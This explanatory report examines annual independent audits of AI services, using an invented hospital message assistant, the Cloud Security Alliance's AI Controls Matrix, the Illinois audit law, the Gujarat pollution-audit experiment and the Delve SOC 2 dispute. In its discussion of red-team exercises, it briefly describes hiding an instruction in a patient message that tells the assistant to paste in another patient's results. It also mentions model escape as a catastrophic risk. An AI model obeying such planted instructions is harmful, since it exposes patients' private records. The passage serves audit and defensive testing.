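# Annual independent audits of AI systems: what assessors test and how scope is divided across the supply chain

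## What an independent audit of an AI service is and who takes part

An independent audit of an AI service is an examination of the service, or of an organisation behind it, against requirements fixed beforehand, by people who neither built it nor run it. It is also called an independent assessment, and the person or firm that carries it out is the assessor. Accountants and inspectors in aviation and food safety have long worked this way, but the practice came late to AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems still get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Auditing AI is difficult partly because an AI service rarely has one maker. One company trains the model, another connects it to data and tools, a third builds the product, and a fourth uses it, so "we had the AI audited" can refer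 to several different examinations.

### A hospital's message assistant

In an invented example, patients write to a hospital through an online portal to ask things like when their scan is, or whether they can take an antihistamine with their blood pressure tablets. The hospital has bought an AI assistant that reads each message, opens the patient's record and writes a reply. Replies about appointments and opening hours go out directly. Clinical replies wait for a nurse, who edits or discards the draft.

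An application company sells the assistant but did not train a model of its own. Its product runs on an orchestration platform, a service that passes text to a model, lets the model use the hospital's record system and calendar, and logs the traffic. The model comes from an AI laboratory, and all of this runs on computers rented from a cloud company. The hospital has a smaller role. Its staff decide which kinds of message may go out without a nurse, which details the assistant uses to look up a patient, and who may change those settings.

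A *control* is a technical or organisational measure meant to reduce a stated risk. The nurse's check is a control against bad medical advice. A platform rule that lets the assistant open only the record of the patient whose message it is answering is a control against one patient learning another's test results. The risk has to be stated because nobody can otherwise tell whether the control works: the nurse's check could work well against bad advice and still be a very bad measure against slow replies.

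*Criteria* are the requirements an assessor judges the service against, which may come from a standard, a law, a contract, or the company's own written policy. Suppose the hospital's contract with the application company requires that replies use no record except the sender's. Without a requirement like this, an assessor could report that the assistant had opened a particular record, but could not conclude that it shouldn't have.

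*Evidence* is whatever the assessor relies on to decide whether the service meets the criteria. Here the assessor reads the platform's settings, draws 200 conversations from the past year's logs, and sends some test messages. In 3 of the 200 conversations, the assistant had opened the wrong record. It looked patients up by phone number, and all three conversations came from mobile phones that two members of a household shared. This is a *finding*, a gap between the evidence and the criteria. *Remediation* is the work of closing the gap. Here that means switching the lookup to patient numbers, then rerunning the shared-phone cases to see whether the switch worked.

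Deciding who that should be is harder than it looks. The platform performs the lookup, the application company set phone numbers as the default, and the hospital never changed that setting. The nurses could not have caught the error because all three replies concerned appointments and went out without review.

### What an audit is not

People use the word "audit" loosely, and several other activities produce reports that a buyer could mistake for an audit. Brundage and colleagues distinguish four terms. Verification confirms that a particular claim is true. Evaluation measures or characterises the properties of a system or of the organisation that operates it. Assessment covers both, and an audit is a systematic kind of assessment in which a qualified party examines records, technology and claims to give others assurance about them. An audit can therefore include most of the activities that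 people confuse with it. The shared-phone fault can illustrate what each of these activities would have caught on its own.

A *model evaluation* measures how a model behaves on a chosen set of tasks. The laboratory could put 2,000 patient questions to its model, have doctors grade the answers, and report how often the advice was unsafe. This is hard to learn from documents. But in the shared-phone cases, the model answered correctly from the record it received. Brundage and colleagues would call it an abstraction error to conclude that the assistant is safe because the model scored well. The error is to treat one component, examined in isolation, as if it were enough to judge the whole. They also point out that benchmarks have other problems, including test questions that have leaked into training data and tests that do not measure what they are supposed to.

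In a *red-team exercise*, people try to make the system misbehave. For example, they might hide an instruction in a patient message that tells the assistant to paste in someone else's results. A single success proves that the weakness exists, without any need for statistics. A failed attempt shows much less, because the defences may be good or the attackers may have lacked skill or time. An exercise held over two weeks in March also can't show whether nurses were actually reading the drafts in October.

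A *penetration test* comes from ordinary computer security and examines the software and networks around the model. Testers might check whether an outsider can log in as a nurse, or whether a patient can reach the record system through the portal. Good testers combine small weaknesses instead of working down a checklist, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to do the same. Of the activities here, this one probably had the best chance of exposing the fault, since a tester would be suspicious of any system that trusts a phone number. It would not show whether the assistant's medical advice is good.

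An audit can lead to *certification*, a formal statement by a certification body that an organisation meets a standard. The best-known such standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers an organisation's management system, the policies and routines by which it governs its AI. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the bodies that issue the certificates (ISO, 2025). An organisation can be certified despite known defects. According to the *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* from the certification body LRQA, a major nonconformity delays approval, but an auditor can recommend approval despite minor ones once the client has proposed how to correct them. The application company could therefore hold a valid certificate, follow a respectable process for choosing its default settings, and still ship the phone-number lookup.

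*Internal review* is the same sort of work done by the organisation's own staff. They know the system and can start quickly, and the hospital's staff might well have thought of shared phones before any outsider did, because they know how families use the portal. But an outside reader lacks a reason to trust a clean result from people whose employer wanted one. The boundary between internal review and independent audit is not always clear. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementing CCM Assurance Audit Controls*, which is guidance for its older cloud catalogue, accepts an internal auditor who had no part in implementing what is being audited. By that standard, the hospital's internal audit department might qualify, but a consultant who had helped configure the assistant would not.

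An audit compares evidence, which can cover a year as well as a day, with criteria that exist before the work starts, and concludes whether the two match. It takes longer and costs more than any single test. It also covers only the components, controls, versions and period in its *scope*, so an assessor who sampled only clinical messages would have missed the shared phones completely. Financial auditors have long faced what Brundage and colleagues describe as an "expectations gap", in which the public believes that an audit rules out fraud but the auditor has agreed to do less than that. AI audits seem likely to have the same problem.

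### The AI Controls Matrix and its parties

The Cloud Security Alliance is a non-profit body that publishes security guidance for industry. Its AI Controls Matrix is a spreadsheet of control objectives, which are short statements of what an organisation should have in place. Each has notes on who owns it and which threats it addresses. The first version appeared in July 2025 with 243 objectives, and version 1.1 followed in June 2026 with 247 across 18 domains (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). One domain, Model Security, has 13 controls for threats such as the poisoning of a model or the theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The matrix also includes all of the Alliance's older Cloud Controls Matrix, so much of it concerns encryption keys, data centres and other matters that also apply to systems without AI, such as payroll software.

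Adopting the matrix is voluntary. A company can answer the accompanying questionnaire, which now has 320 questions, and submit its answers to a registry. The Alliance calls this self-assessment Level 1 of its STAR for AI programme. Level 2 is a certification based on a third-party audit.

The Cloud Security Alliance sorts organisations into four AI roles, with a cloud provider beneath them. The definitions below follow its *AI Controls Matrix* (2025).

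| Party | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Develops, trains and distributes AI models, including fine-tuned ones | The laboratory |
| Orchestration provider (the Alliance's "orchestrated service provider") | Runs the platform that integrates and governs models inside a business | The platform company |
| Application provider | Builds the product that people use, on top of a model | The company that sells the assistant |
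| AI customer | Uses the service and answers for the controls inside its own organisation | The hospital |
| Cloud service provider | Supplies the infrastructure that hosts everything else | The company that rents out the computers |

These are roles, and a company can have more than one. If the laboratory also ran the platform, it would be both model provider and orchestration provider. Fine-tuning can also give a company a second role. If the application company trained the laboratory's model further on ten years of nurses' replies and sold the result, it could fairly be called a model provider too, and an assessor would have reason to ask whose replies they were and whether they still contained patient names. A hospital whose own programmers built an assistant directly on the platform would be both application provider and customer. In the example, each party has only one role, but many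 real arrangements are more complicated.

The cloud provider is a slightly different case, since the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* carry over audit steps from the older cloud catalogue. The reason is presumably that renting out computers changes little when the customer runs AI on them.

### Control A&A-02

The first domain of the matrix, Audit and Assurance, has six controls, including ones for audit policy, risk-based planning, and compliance with laws and contracts. A&A-05 covers managing the audit process. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's guidance for this control, an AI provider should keep model documentation, training datasets, logs of the model in use, security configurations and output tests as evidence. The provider should also be able to trace that evidence to particular model versions and deployed systems. This matters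 because a log from a model the laboratory has since replaced is evidence about a service the hospital no longer uses. For A&A-06, which covers remediation, the Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) tell the auditor to check that every finding has a documented plan with an owner, timestamps, a status and proof of completion.

The requirement for the audit itself is A&A-02. Its full text, as it stands in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026), is one sentence:

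> Conduct independent audit and assurance assessments according to relevant standards at least annually.

The sentence doesn't concern AI specifically, and it also appears in the Cloud Controls Matrix, where it applies to any cloud service. Any AI-specific content is in the six guidelines under it, which the Alliance addresses jointly to model, application and orchestration providers.

The guideline on **planning and execution** is the most substantial. It says providers should engage qualified assessors with AI expertise, keep them independent of the teams that develop and operate the system, agree on objectives and scope, and develop methods of testing, "including adversarial testing where applicable". The Alliance does not explain there when adversarial testing applies or who decides, so a company could argue that its system didn't need it and satisfy A&A-02 with interviews and documents.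 The companion steps for auditors are somewhat firmer. For an application provider, the Cloud Security Alliance has the auditor look for records of red teaming or penetration testing by independent specialists, though this is much weaker than having the auditor run the tests. The hospital's assistant reads whatever anyone with a portal account types, and it can open medical records, so it is hard to see why adversarial testing would not apply to it. A tool that only picks an answer from a fixed list of opening hours has a better case for an exemption.

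On **alignment with standards**, the Alliance names ISO/IEC 42001, the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001, its own AI Security Framework and the requirements of the provider's industry. It does not rank them, so two providers could meet A&A-02 in the same year through rather different audits.

**Documentation and reporting** means keeping records of method and findings, writing clear reports, preserving the evidence, and sharing results with "relevant stakeholders". The Alliance mentions senior management and compliance teams among these stakeholders, but not customers. Yet the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) instructs customers such as the hospital to obtain the provider's report or certificate, look for gaps that matter to their use, and raise concerns. A hospital that wants to follow these instructions should secure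 the right to see the report before it signs the contract.

The guideline on **frequency** calls for scheduled audits at least once a year and after significant changes, with criteria updated for new threats. The sentence in A&A-02 mentions only the yearly audit. **Quality assurance** means checking the assessor's qualifications and independence, validating the methods, and making sure the work covers the critical areas. These checks are sound, but the provider makes them, and it also hired the assessor.

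The **scope** of each provider's assessment should be the components, processes and data for which that provider is responsible. Some such rule is unavoidable because the application company cannot inspect the laboratory's training data. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), the auditor therefore confirms that training environments and data pipelines were in scope, which would make little sense for a company that only builds a portal. However, a fault can arise from how several providers' components work together. In the case of the shared phones, the laboratory's model answered from the record it received, the platform looked up the phone number it received, and the application company had documented its default setting. Three assessors could each write a clean report without any of them catching the problem.

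The Cloud Security Alliance has partly anticipated this problem. For the orchestration provider, its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) call for end-to-end assessments of workflows and tell the auditor to check whether those assessments covered other companies' connected models and services. Such an assessment might have exposed the fault if the assessor had tested the platform with the hospital's settings. Brundage and colleagues consider an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model, one at or near the state of the art, fully credible only if someone has also audited the model.

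The Alliance's documents are hard to reconcile on what the hospital, as the customer, should do. The six guidelines are for providers, and under A&A-02 the customer only has to review the provider's assessment. But the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), released the same day, call for the auditor to confirm that the customer does not rely solely on its providers' audits and that its own use of AI is independently assessed at least once a year. It would be a mistake for the hospital to review only the provider's assessment, because the phone-number setting was in the hospital's own configuration, where a supplier's assessor had little reason to look. A hospital could still defend doing so, since the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM Auditing Guidelines* page describes the audit steps as neither exhaustive nor prescriptive.

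### Who requires an audit

For many organisations, an independent AI audit is still either voluntary or a condition of making a sale. Customers write audit requirements into contracts. The Cloud Security Alliance encourages this in its guidance for auditing customers, which includes a step to confirm that procurement policies and contracts state which audits a vendor must undergo. Under voluntary standards, a company also needs an outside audit to get a Level 2 listing from the Alliance or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to show buyers.

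Few laws require annual audits of AI systems, and those that do are narrow. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of the automated tools that employers use in hiring, and Illinois will require large AI developers to retain an independent auditor every year from January 2028 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). In the example, the Illinois law could apply only to the laboratory, and only if it is large enough.

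The hospital therefore relies mostly on its contract with the application company, which requires an independent assessment every year and gives the hospital the right to read the report. It has no contract with the platform company or the laboratory, so it has to learn about them through the application company.

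## Keeping the assessor independent of the company it audits

The application company in the example must give the hospital an independent assessment every year. The company chooses the assessor, negotiates the fee and hopes the report will help it sell to other hospitals. The report's trustworthiness depends largely on which ties between the company and the assessor are ruled out by the word "independent".

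Auditors use "independent" in two senses. An assessor is independent *in fact* if only the evidence and the criteria influence the conclusion, and independent *in appearance* if an outsider who knew all the assessor's dealings with the company would have no good reason to suspect any other influence. An assessor can have either kind of independence without the other. A woman whose brother runs the application company might audit it honestly, but the hospital would still be right to want someone else. A man with no visible ties might have taken a secret payment. Most rules on independence concern appearance because nobody can inspect an assessor's state of mind.

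Auditors call anything that could bias the assessor's judgement a threat, whether or not it has done so. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* explains the procedure for American accountants, who identify the threats, decide which are significant, and apply safeguards against those. If the safeguards don't reduce a threat to an acceptable level, the accountant should decline or leave the job.

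### Threats to independence in the hospital example

If a senior partner at the audit firm owns 2% of the application company, the partner profits from a clean report because it helps the company sell. It is hard to think of a safeguard other than selling the shares or hiring another firm. A *financial interest* in the other direction is easier to overlook. If the application company's founder owned a fifth of the audit firm, the assessor would be auditing a company founded by one of its own owners. Small indirect stakes are harder to handle. An assessor whose pension tracks the whole stock market probably owns a tiny share of the cloud company, and a rule that excluded everyone with such a stake would leave hardly anyone to do audits.

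*Pay that depends on the result* is the most obvious threat. Few companies would write a bonus for a clean report into a contract, so the link is more likely to be indirect. For example, the application company might agree to pay the assessor once the hospital renews its subscription. That contract doesn't mention findings, but the hospital might well not renew after reading that the assistant had opened the wrong patients' records, so a bad report could cost the assessor its fee.

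*Reviewing one's own work* is a problem even when no money is at stake. If a consultancy set up the record lookup in spring, using phone numbers, and audited the assistant in autumn, it would have to report its own mistake. It might not notice the mistake, because people who thought phone numbers were sensible in spring will probably still think so. A milder version of this problem is hard to avoid, because an assessor who finds the shared-phone fault and recommends patient numbers will return a year later to judge whether they work. Most people would accept this because the company made the decision, but they should be more concerned if the assessor had also written the new lookup.

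*Familiarity* can threaten an assessor's independence. By her sixth annual visit, for example, a lead assessor may know the application company's engineers so well that when one of them says the three wrong-record conversations are leftover test data, she doesn't ask for proof, though she would have in her first year. But familiarity also helps her, because she knows which logs tend to go missing when the platform restarts, and a newcomer might need weeks to learn that. Firms often compromise by replacing the lead assessor every few years and keeping some of the team.

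The hope of future employment is probably the threat to independence that is hardest to police. A laboratory would like to hire people who are good at finding weaknesses in models, and those people may well want to work there. No money changes hands during the audit, and there may not even be a job offer, so neither side has anything to declare. An audit firm can require its staff to report job talks and wait a year or two before joining a client, but that is a lot to ask of someone early in a career.

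### Separate from the team, or separate from the company

The planning guideline in the AI Controls Matrix requires assessors to be independent of the teams that develop and operate the system. This addresses little beyond self-review, and it does not require an outside firm. In its audit steps for cloud providers, the Cloud Security Alliance has the auditor check that the company's audit charter guarantees independence, impartiality and objectivity, and that senior management oversees the independence of the process. An audit charter usually gives an internal audit department its authority, so the Alliance seems to have had such departments at least partly in mind.

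Suppose the application company has four internal auditors who have never worked on the assistant. They would meet the Alliance's wording, and they have no earlier work to defend. But the company pays their salaries, perhaps partly in shares, and their promotions may depend on managers who want the sale. Reporting to the board instead of the head of sales helps, but they still work for the company they are auditing.

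Illinois requires a third party, which would exclude all four of them. Being a third party isn't enough, since the consultancy that chose phone numbers is also one. A buyer should want an assessor that is separate from both the work and the company, because an assessor can be separate from one but not the other. The hospital's contract specifies only an "independent assessment", so the application company could in good faith hand over a report by its own internal auditors. The hospital could have prevented this by adding a sentence that asked for an outside firm that had no part in building or configuring the assistant.

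### The audit provisions of the Illinois Act

Section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Public Act 104-0538) requires "large frontier developers" to have independent audits. California's and New York's laws on frontier AI developers do not require them, according to the law firm Cooley. A frontier developer trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large one also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, together with its affiliates. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later.

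Each year the developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with section 10, which covers the developer's published framework for managing catastrophic risks, the reports it publishes with new models, and the accuracy of its statements about those risks. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A reply that discloses another patient's scan date falls far below this threshold. The duty to report safety incidents to the state is in section 15, so an auditor who kept strictly to the wording of 10(d) would not need to check compliance with it. However, the framework must describe how the developer responds to incidents.

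A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The partner's shares and the founder's stake would both break this rule. The Illinois General Assembly set no minimum and did not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether shares held through a pension fund count. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results. This probably rules out the fee that is due when a customer renews, though a lawyer could argue that the fee depends on the customer's decision, not on the audit.

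The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. The auditor must get access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. The developer may impose security protocols, including restricting note-taking and copying, forbidding the auditor to keep or remove materials, requiring the auditor to read them on its premises, and demanding confidentiality. These precautions are understandable for a company guarding model weights, but they might leave the auditor with few notes to support findings that the developer disputes.

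The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and give any recommendations for improvement. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for compliance have real authority. The report must describe the method and the information reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign it. It must also list everyone involved, any conflicts of interest they had, and the firm's procedures for managing those conflicts.

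Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must put a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove what it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must generally describe and justify what it has removed. If the two state bodies ask for the report, the developer may redact that copy too. It must keep the full version for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years.

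A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. Only the Attorney General can sue. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who writes a false report.

It also doesn't bar firms from auditing their own work, limit how many years a firm can audit the same developer, or require a waiting period before an auditor takes a job with the developer. A firm that helped write the developer's framework could perhaps audit it later, unless its consulting fees count as a financial interest. The report's list of conflicts would at least show readers some of these ties. The larger gap is that the developer still chooses the auditor, pays it, and decides whether to hire it again.

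### Whether the payer bends the audit

Critics of this sort of arrangement often say that whoever pays the auditor bends the audit. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The company wants a favourable report more than it wants an accurate one.
2. The company can reward a favourable report and punish an unfavourable one.
3. An auditor has more to gain by pleasing the company than it would lose if someone exposed a false report.
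4. Readers usually can't tell a false report from a true one.

If all of this holds, audits that companies buy for themselves will tend to be too favourable.

Companies may not always prefer flattery. The application company would surely rather hear about the shared phones from an assessor than from a patient's lawyer. But it would like to hear about them privately, and the more widely a report circulates, the more a company will want mild wording. Cooley warns AI developers that the Illinois reports could become roadmaps for regulators and evidence in lawsuits. This advice is sensible, but it also gives developers a reason to prefer a lenient auditor.

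A company's power to reward or punish its assessor comes more from choosing the assessor than from paying it. If a court appointed the assessor and billed the application company, the company would pay without being able to influence the result. Under the Illinois Act, a laboratory can't pay extra for a clean report, but it can hire a different assessor next year, and the current one can work this out without being threatened. Having the customer pay isn't a perfect solution either. A hospital that commissioned the audit would have no wish to favor the application company, but it might not want the report to say that its own settings had caused the fault.

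The usual defence of letting companies hire their own auditors is that auditors depend on being trusted, so they have a lot to lose from a scandal. This risk is the main check on them, but it works only if somebody eventually finds out that a report was wrong. In the hospital's case, a reader could find that out only by rerunning the tests or waiting for a patient to complain.

### The Gujarat experiment

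How to keep an auditor independent is partly an empirical question, and an unusually good experiment on it comes from outside AI. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat and reported it in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013). Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire and pay an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator.

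The scheme already had several safeguards. Each audit team had four members with relevant degrees, needed recertification every two years, and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. The researchers estimated that a thorough audit cost 20,000 to 40,000 rupees (about $425 to $850 at the time), with textile plants at the top of that range. Most of the plants were textile plants, yet the average payment was about 24,000 rupees, and people in the business said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. Many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or left because they could not do accurate work at a profit.

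The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. About half stayed in the ordinary scheme. For the other 233, Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once. They assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year. They also had technical staff from other institutions do "back-checks", repeating the measurements from a random 20% of the auditors' visits, typically about six days later. In the second year they tied the fee to accuracy, paying the least accurate third of auditors 35,000 rupees and the most accurate third 52,500.

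In the ordinary scheme, auditors reported 73% of their readings for particulates (soot and dust from a plant's chimney) as just below the legal limit, at 75% to 100% of it. Back-checks at those plants put only 19% of readings in that range, and the true levels were generally much higher. Under the new arrangements, auditors put 39% of readings in that range, compared with 14% in the back-checks. The excess therefore fell from 54 percentage points to 25, a big improvement, though many reports were still doubtful. The pattern was similar for the other pollutants.

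About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants and found lower concentrations where auditing had been stricter. Presumably the owners cut pollution because they expected the regulator to act on honest reports. In a separate part of the experiment, the researchers roughly doubled government inspections, from two a year to four. Inspectors cited more plants for violations, but the preliminary analysis found no clear fall in pollution. Under both audit schemes, around three plants in ten submitted no report.

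This comparison can't establish which of the changes produced the result, because the treated plants got random assignment, central payment, back-checks and a higher fee together. The higher fee may have mattered because it gave auditors enough money to take the measurements. But that explanation is incomplete, because a plant that had to pay more and still chose its own auditor could look for one willing to report compliance.

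A higher fee gives an auditor the money to measure honestly, but little reason to report honestly. The older safeguards of degree requirements, recertification and a three-year limit did not produce truthful reports while the plants hired the auditors, although no experiment tested those safeguards.

The Illinois Act resembles the ordinary Gujarat scheme more than the experimental one:

| | Gujarat, ordinary scheme | Gujarat, experiment | Illinois Act |
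|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | A random draw each year | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | The developer |
| Fee | Whatever the two agree | Fixed at first, then tied to accuracy | Whatever the two agree, but not tied to results |
| Repeat checks of the auditor's work | Very little oversight | A random 20% of visits | No provision |
| Limit on years with one client | Three in a row | A new draw each year | No provision |

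### How far Gujarat carries over to AI

Back-checks, in which a second team repeats an auditor's tests, would be much better at catching an invented test than a lenient opinion. When an environmental auditor compares the concentration of a pollutant with a limit, another team can measure the same chimney a week later. Parts of an AI audit can be repeated in a similar way. A second assessor could send the shared-phone messages again to the same version of the assistant, or draw another 200 conversations from the logs. But whether a laboratory has "substantially complied" with its own framework is a matter of judgement, and two honest auditors could disagree about it.

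Random assignment of auditors is harder to copy. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered than the researchers could use, but few firms can examine a frontier model. Their specialties also differ, so a random draw might assign a laboratory a specialist in hiring software, or a firm that had just worked for its main competitor.

A shortage of auditors probably reduces a laboratory's influence over the one it pays, because it is harder to shop around for a lenient auditor. An auditor with a queue of clients can afford to lose one, and a laboratory that dismisses its auditor may struggle to find another. But there are also few large laboratories, which probably makes auditors more dependent on the clients they have. If three laboratories supply nearly all of an auditor's income, losing one could put the auditor out of business.

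The other parts of the Gujarat scheme do not need many audit firms. Developers could pay into a fund, and a regulator could use it to appoint an auditor from a short list and have a second firm repeat a tenth of the tests. A dozen hospitals that use the same assistant could similarly choose the assessor together and have the application company pay a fixed fee. These arrangements would cost more than the usual one, and nobody has shown that they work for AI, but they would address the company's power to choose its auditor, which the Illinois Act does not.

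### The Delve affair

In 2026 a dispute broke out over SOC 2 audits, which many AI companies already buy. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on how well a company's controls protect its customers' data. Compliance-automation firms such as Delve sell software that gathers the evidence for these reports, and some also introduce their clients to auditors.

In March an anonymous author, DeepDelver (2026), accused the company Delve of faking compliance for hundreds of clients. DeepDelver, who claimed to work for one of those clients, alleged that Delve supplied invented evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never happened, and wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions in advance. Delve also allegedly sent more than 99% of its recent clients to two audit firms that approved the reports without real checks. By DeepDelver's account, a salesperson cut the price of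 a SOC 2 package from $15,000 to $6,000 and added an ISO 27001 certification and a 200-hour penetration test. If that is accurate, spending the entire $6,000 on the penetration test would have paid for it at only $30 per hour and left nothing for either audit.

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denied all this. The company said that licensed independent auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, that clients can bring their own auditor, and that the board minutes are templates for clients to adapt. It also argued that reports will resemble one another when companies follow the same standard, which is true up to a point. In a later post, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Kaushik admitted that Delve "fell short" of its own standard as it grew. The company was removing some audit firms from its network, offering every active client a free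 re-audit, and halting any automation that touched audit work. But he maintained that the posts mixed fabricated claims with stolen data taken out of context, and that their author was an attacker who had bought Delve's service under false pretences.

LiteLLM, whose software connects applications to AI models, had hired Delve for two security certifications. Digital Today reported that LiteLLM publicly ended the relationship and said it would redo the certifications through another company. This came shortly after malware that steals login details hit LiteLLM's open-source version. The malware doesn't show that the certifications were unsound, because attackers also get into companies with genuine ones. The start-up investor Y Combinator parted ways with Delve in early April, according to a TechCrunch report summarised by Observatorio Global UDLAP. Both departures show that Delve had lost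 the confidence of organisations close to it, but neither proves that it fabricated evidence.

Delve itself described a process in which clients received a draft report to edit before the licensed auditors tested the controls, so this important detail does not depend on DeepDelver. The auditors may all have tested thoroughly and rewritten whatever was wrong, but an outsider would still have good reason to wonder whether they did, which is enough to damage independence in appearance.

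The threat to independence here came from a software vendor. An auditor that gets most of its clients from one vendor has a reason to please it, but lists of threats tend to concentrate on the auditor and the company it audits. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, published the month before DeepDelver's post, warned that accountants put their independence in question if they accept unrealistic deadlines or if the platform that refers clients promises favourable outcomes. The journal's April article on tool providers also warned about vendors that sell the audit as part of a package and set its fee.

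This problem affects buyers such as the hospital as well as accountants. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) cautions that companies that relied on flawed certifications may be liable for them. Before relying on the application company's report, the hospital could ask who introduced the assessor, who set the fee and who wrote the first draft.

The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, responded to the wider problem through peer review, in which accountants inspect other firms' work. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes an alert of May 2026, without naming Delve. If a firm's SOC 2 reports have identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, the reviewer should conclude that the work did not meet professional standards. A single report often doesn't reveal this, because a template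 can look fine on its own. Reviewers who see warning signs may pull several reports, often about five, and compare them with each other and with the previous year's. This is the profession's closest equivalent to Gujarat's back-checks, but reviewers compare files and do not return to the client to repeat the measurements.

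## Assessor competence and selection

An assessor with no ties to the company can still miss a fault. *Competence* is the ability to choose tests that could expose a failure, carry them out properly and understand the results. Suppose an auditor who is independent of the application company draws 200 conversations from the logs. She confirms that each has a timestamp and that a nurse approved every clinical reply. She doesn't think to check whether the assistant opened the record of the patient who wrote, so her report is wrong even though it is honest.

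An assessor's incompetence usually benefits the audited company, because assessors can't report faults they don't notice. A company that wanted an easy audit could therefore hire a fully independent firm that knows little about AI, and rules on shareholdings and fees would not prevent it.

The skills an assessor needs also depend on the job. Someone who can quickly get a chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions may not know how to sample a year of nurses' approvals, while an experienced accountant may know how to sample the approvals but not how to test the chatbot. An audit that requires both skills usually needs a team. Even a good team works with imperfect tools. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes assessing AI as an open technical problem, partly because it is hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors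 want them to measure.

### Experts with ties to the laboratories

The people who know frontier models best have often worked for the companies that build them, since few other organisations can afford to. An engineer who spent three years on a laboratory's safety team knows which tests its models tend to pass for the wrong reasons. She may also own shares in the laboratory, have friends there, and believe in methods she helped invent. A waiting period before she can audit the laboratory weakens these ties, but it also makes her knowledge less current, because the laboratory may replace its models and tools within a year.

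Firms have the same problem. In The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), James and Chase Malackowski, who run an AI assurance company and would gain from a bigger market, write that the large accounting firms know how to audit an organisation against a set of controls but have not yet added frontier-model expertise to their methods. They say specialised evaluation firms have that expertise but test models rather than attest to compliance, and many have research relationships with the developers. The Illinois Act bars a financial interest, and free early access to a laboratory's model may not count as one, so the Malackowskis go too far when they write that Illinois forbids such relationships.

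An audit team can include people with ties to the laboratory being audited without letting them decide the outcome. A former safety engineer from the laboratory could explain how it works and suggest tests, while colleagues with no connection to it run the tests and write the conclusion. This works less well if the engineer is the only team member who can interpret the results.

### Licences and accreditation

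In the United States, state boards license public accountants who have met education and experience requirements and passed an exam, and they can revoke the licence. Only licensed firms can issue attestation reports, including SOC 2 reports, under the AICPA's standards. A licensed accountant has shown that she knows how to gather evidence and form an opinion, but she may never have tested a language model. If she brings in a specialist, as the standards permit, she remains responsible for the opinion, so she has to know enough to notice when the specialist is wrong.

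Certification bodies can seek accreditation from an organization such as UKAS in Britain, which reviews their procedures and observes some of their audits. Accreditation is based on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. Under that standard, certification bodies may not sell consulting on management systems, and anyone who has advised a client may not audit that client for two years. The person who decides whether to certify must not have taken part in the audit. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for AI, including what auditors need to know about the technology and how much time an audit should take.

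Accreditation covers AI knowledge more directly than an accountant's licence does, but only for audits of management systems. It is also optional, so an unaccredited body can issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. A buyer should check the accreditor's register to confirm that the body is accredited for that standard.

### California's two laws

Some states have begun to oversee AI assessors directly. On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on the subject, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

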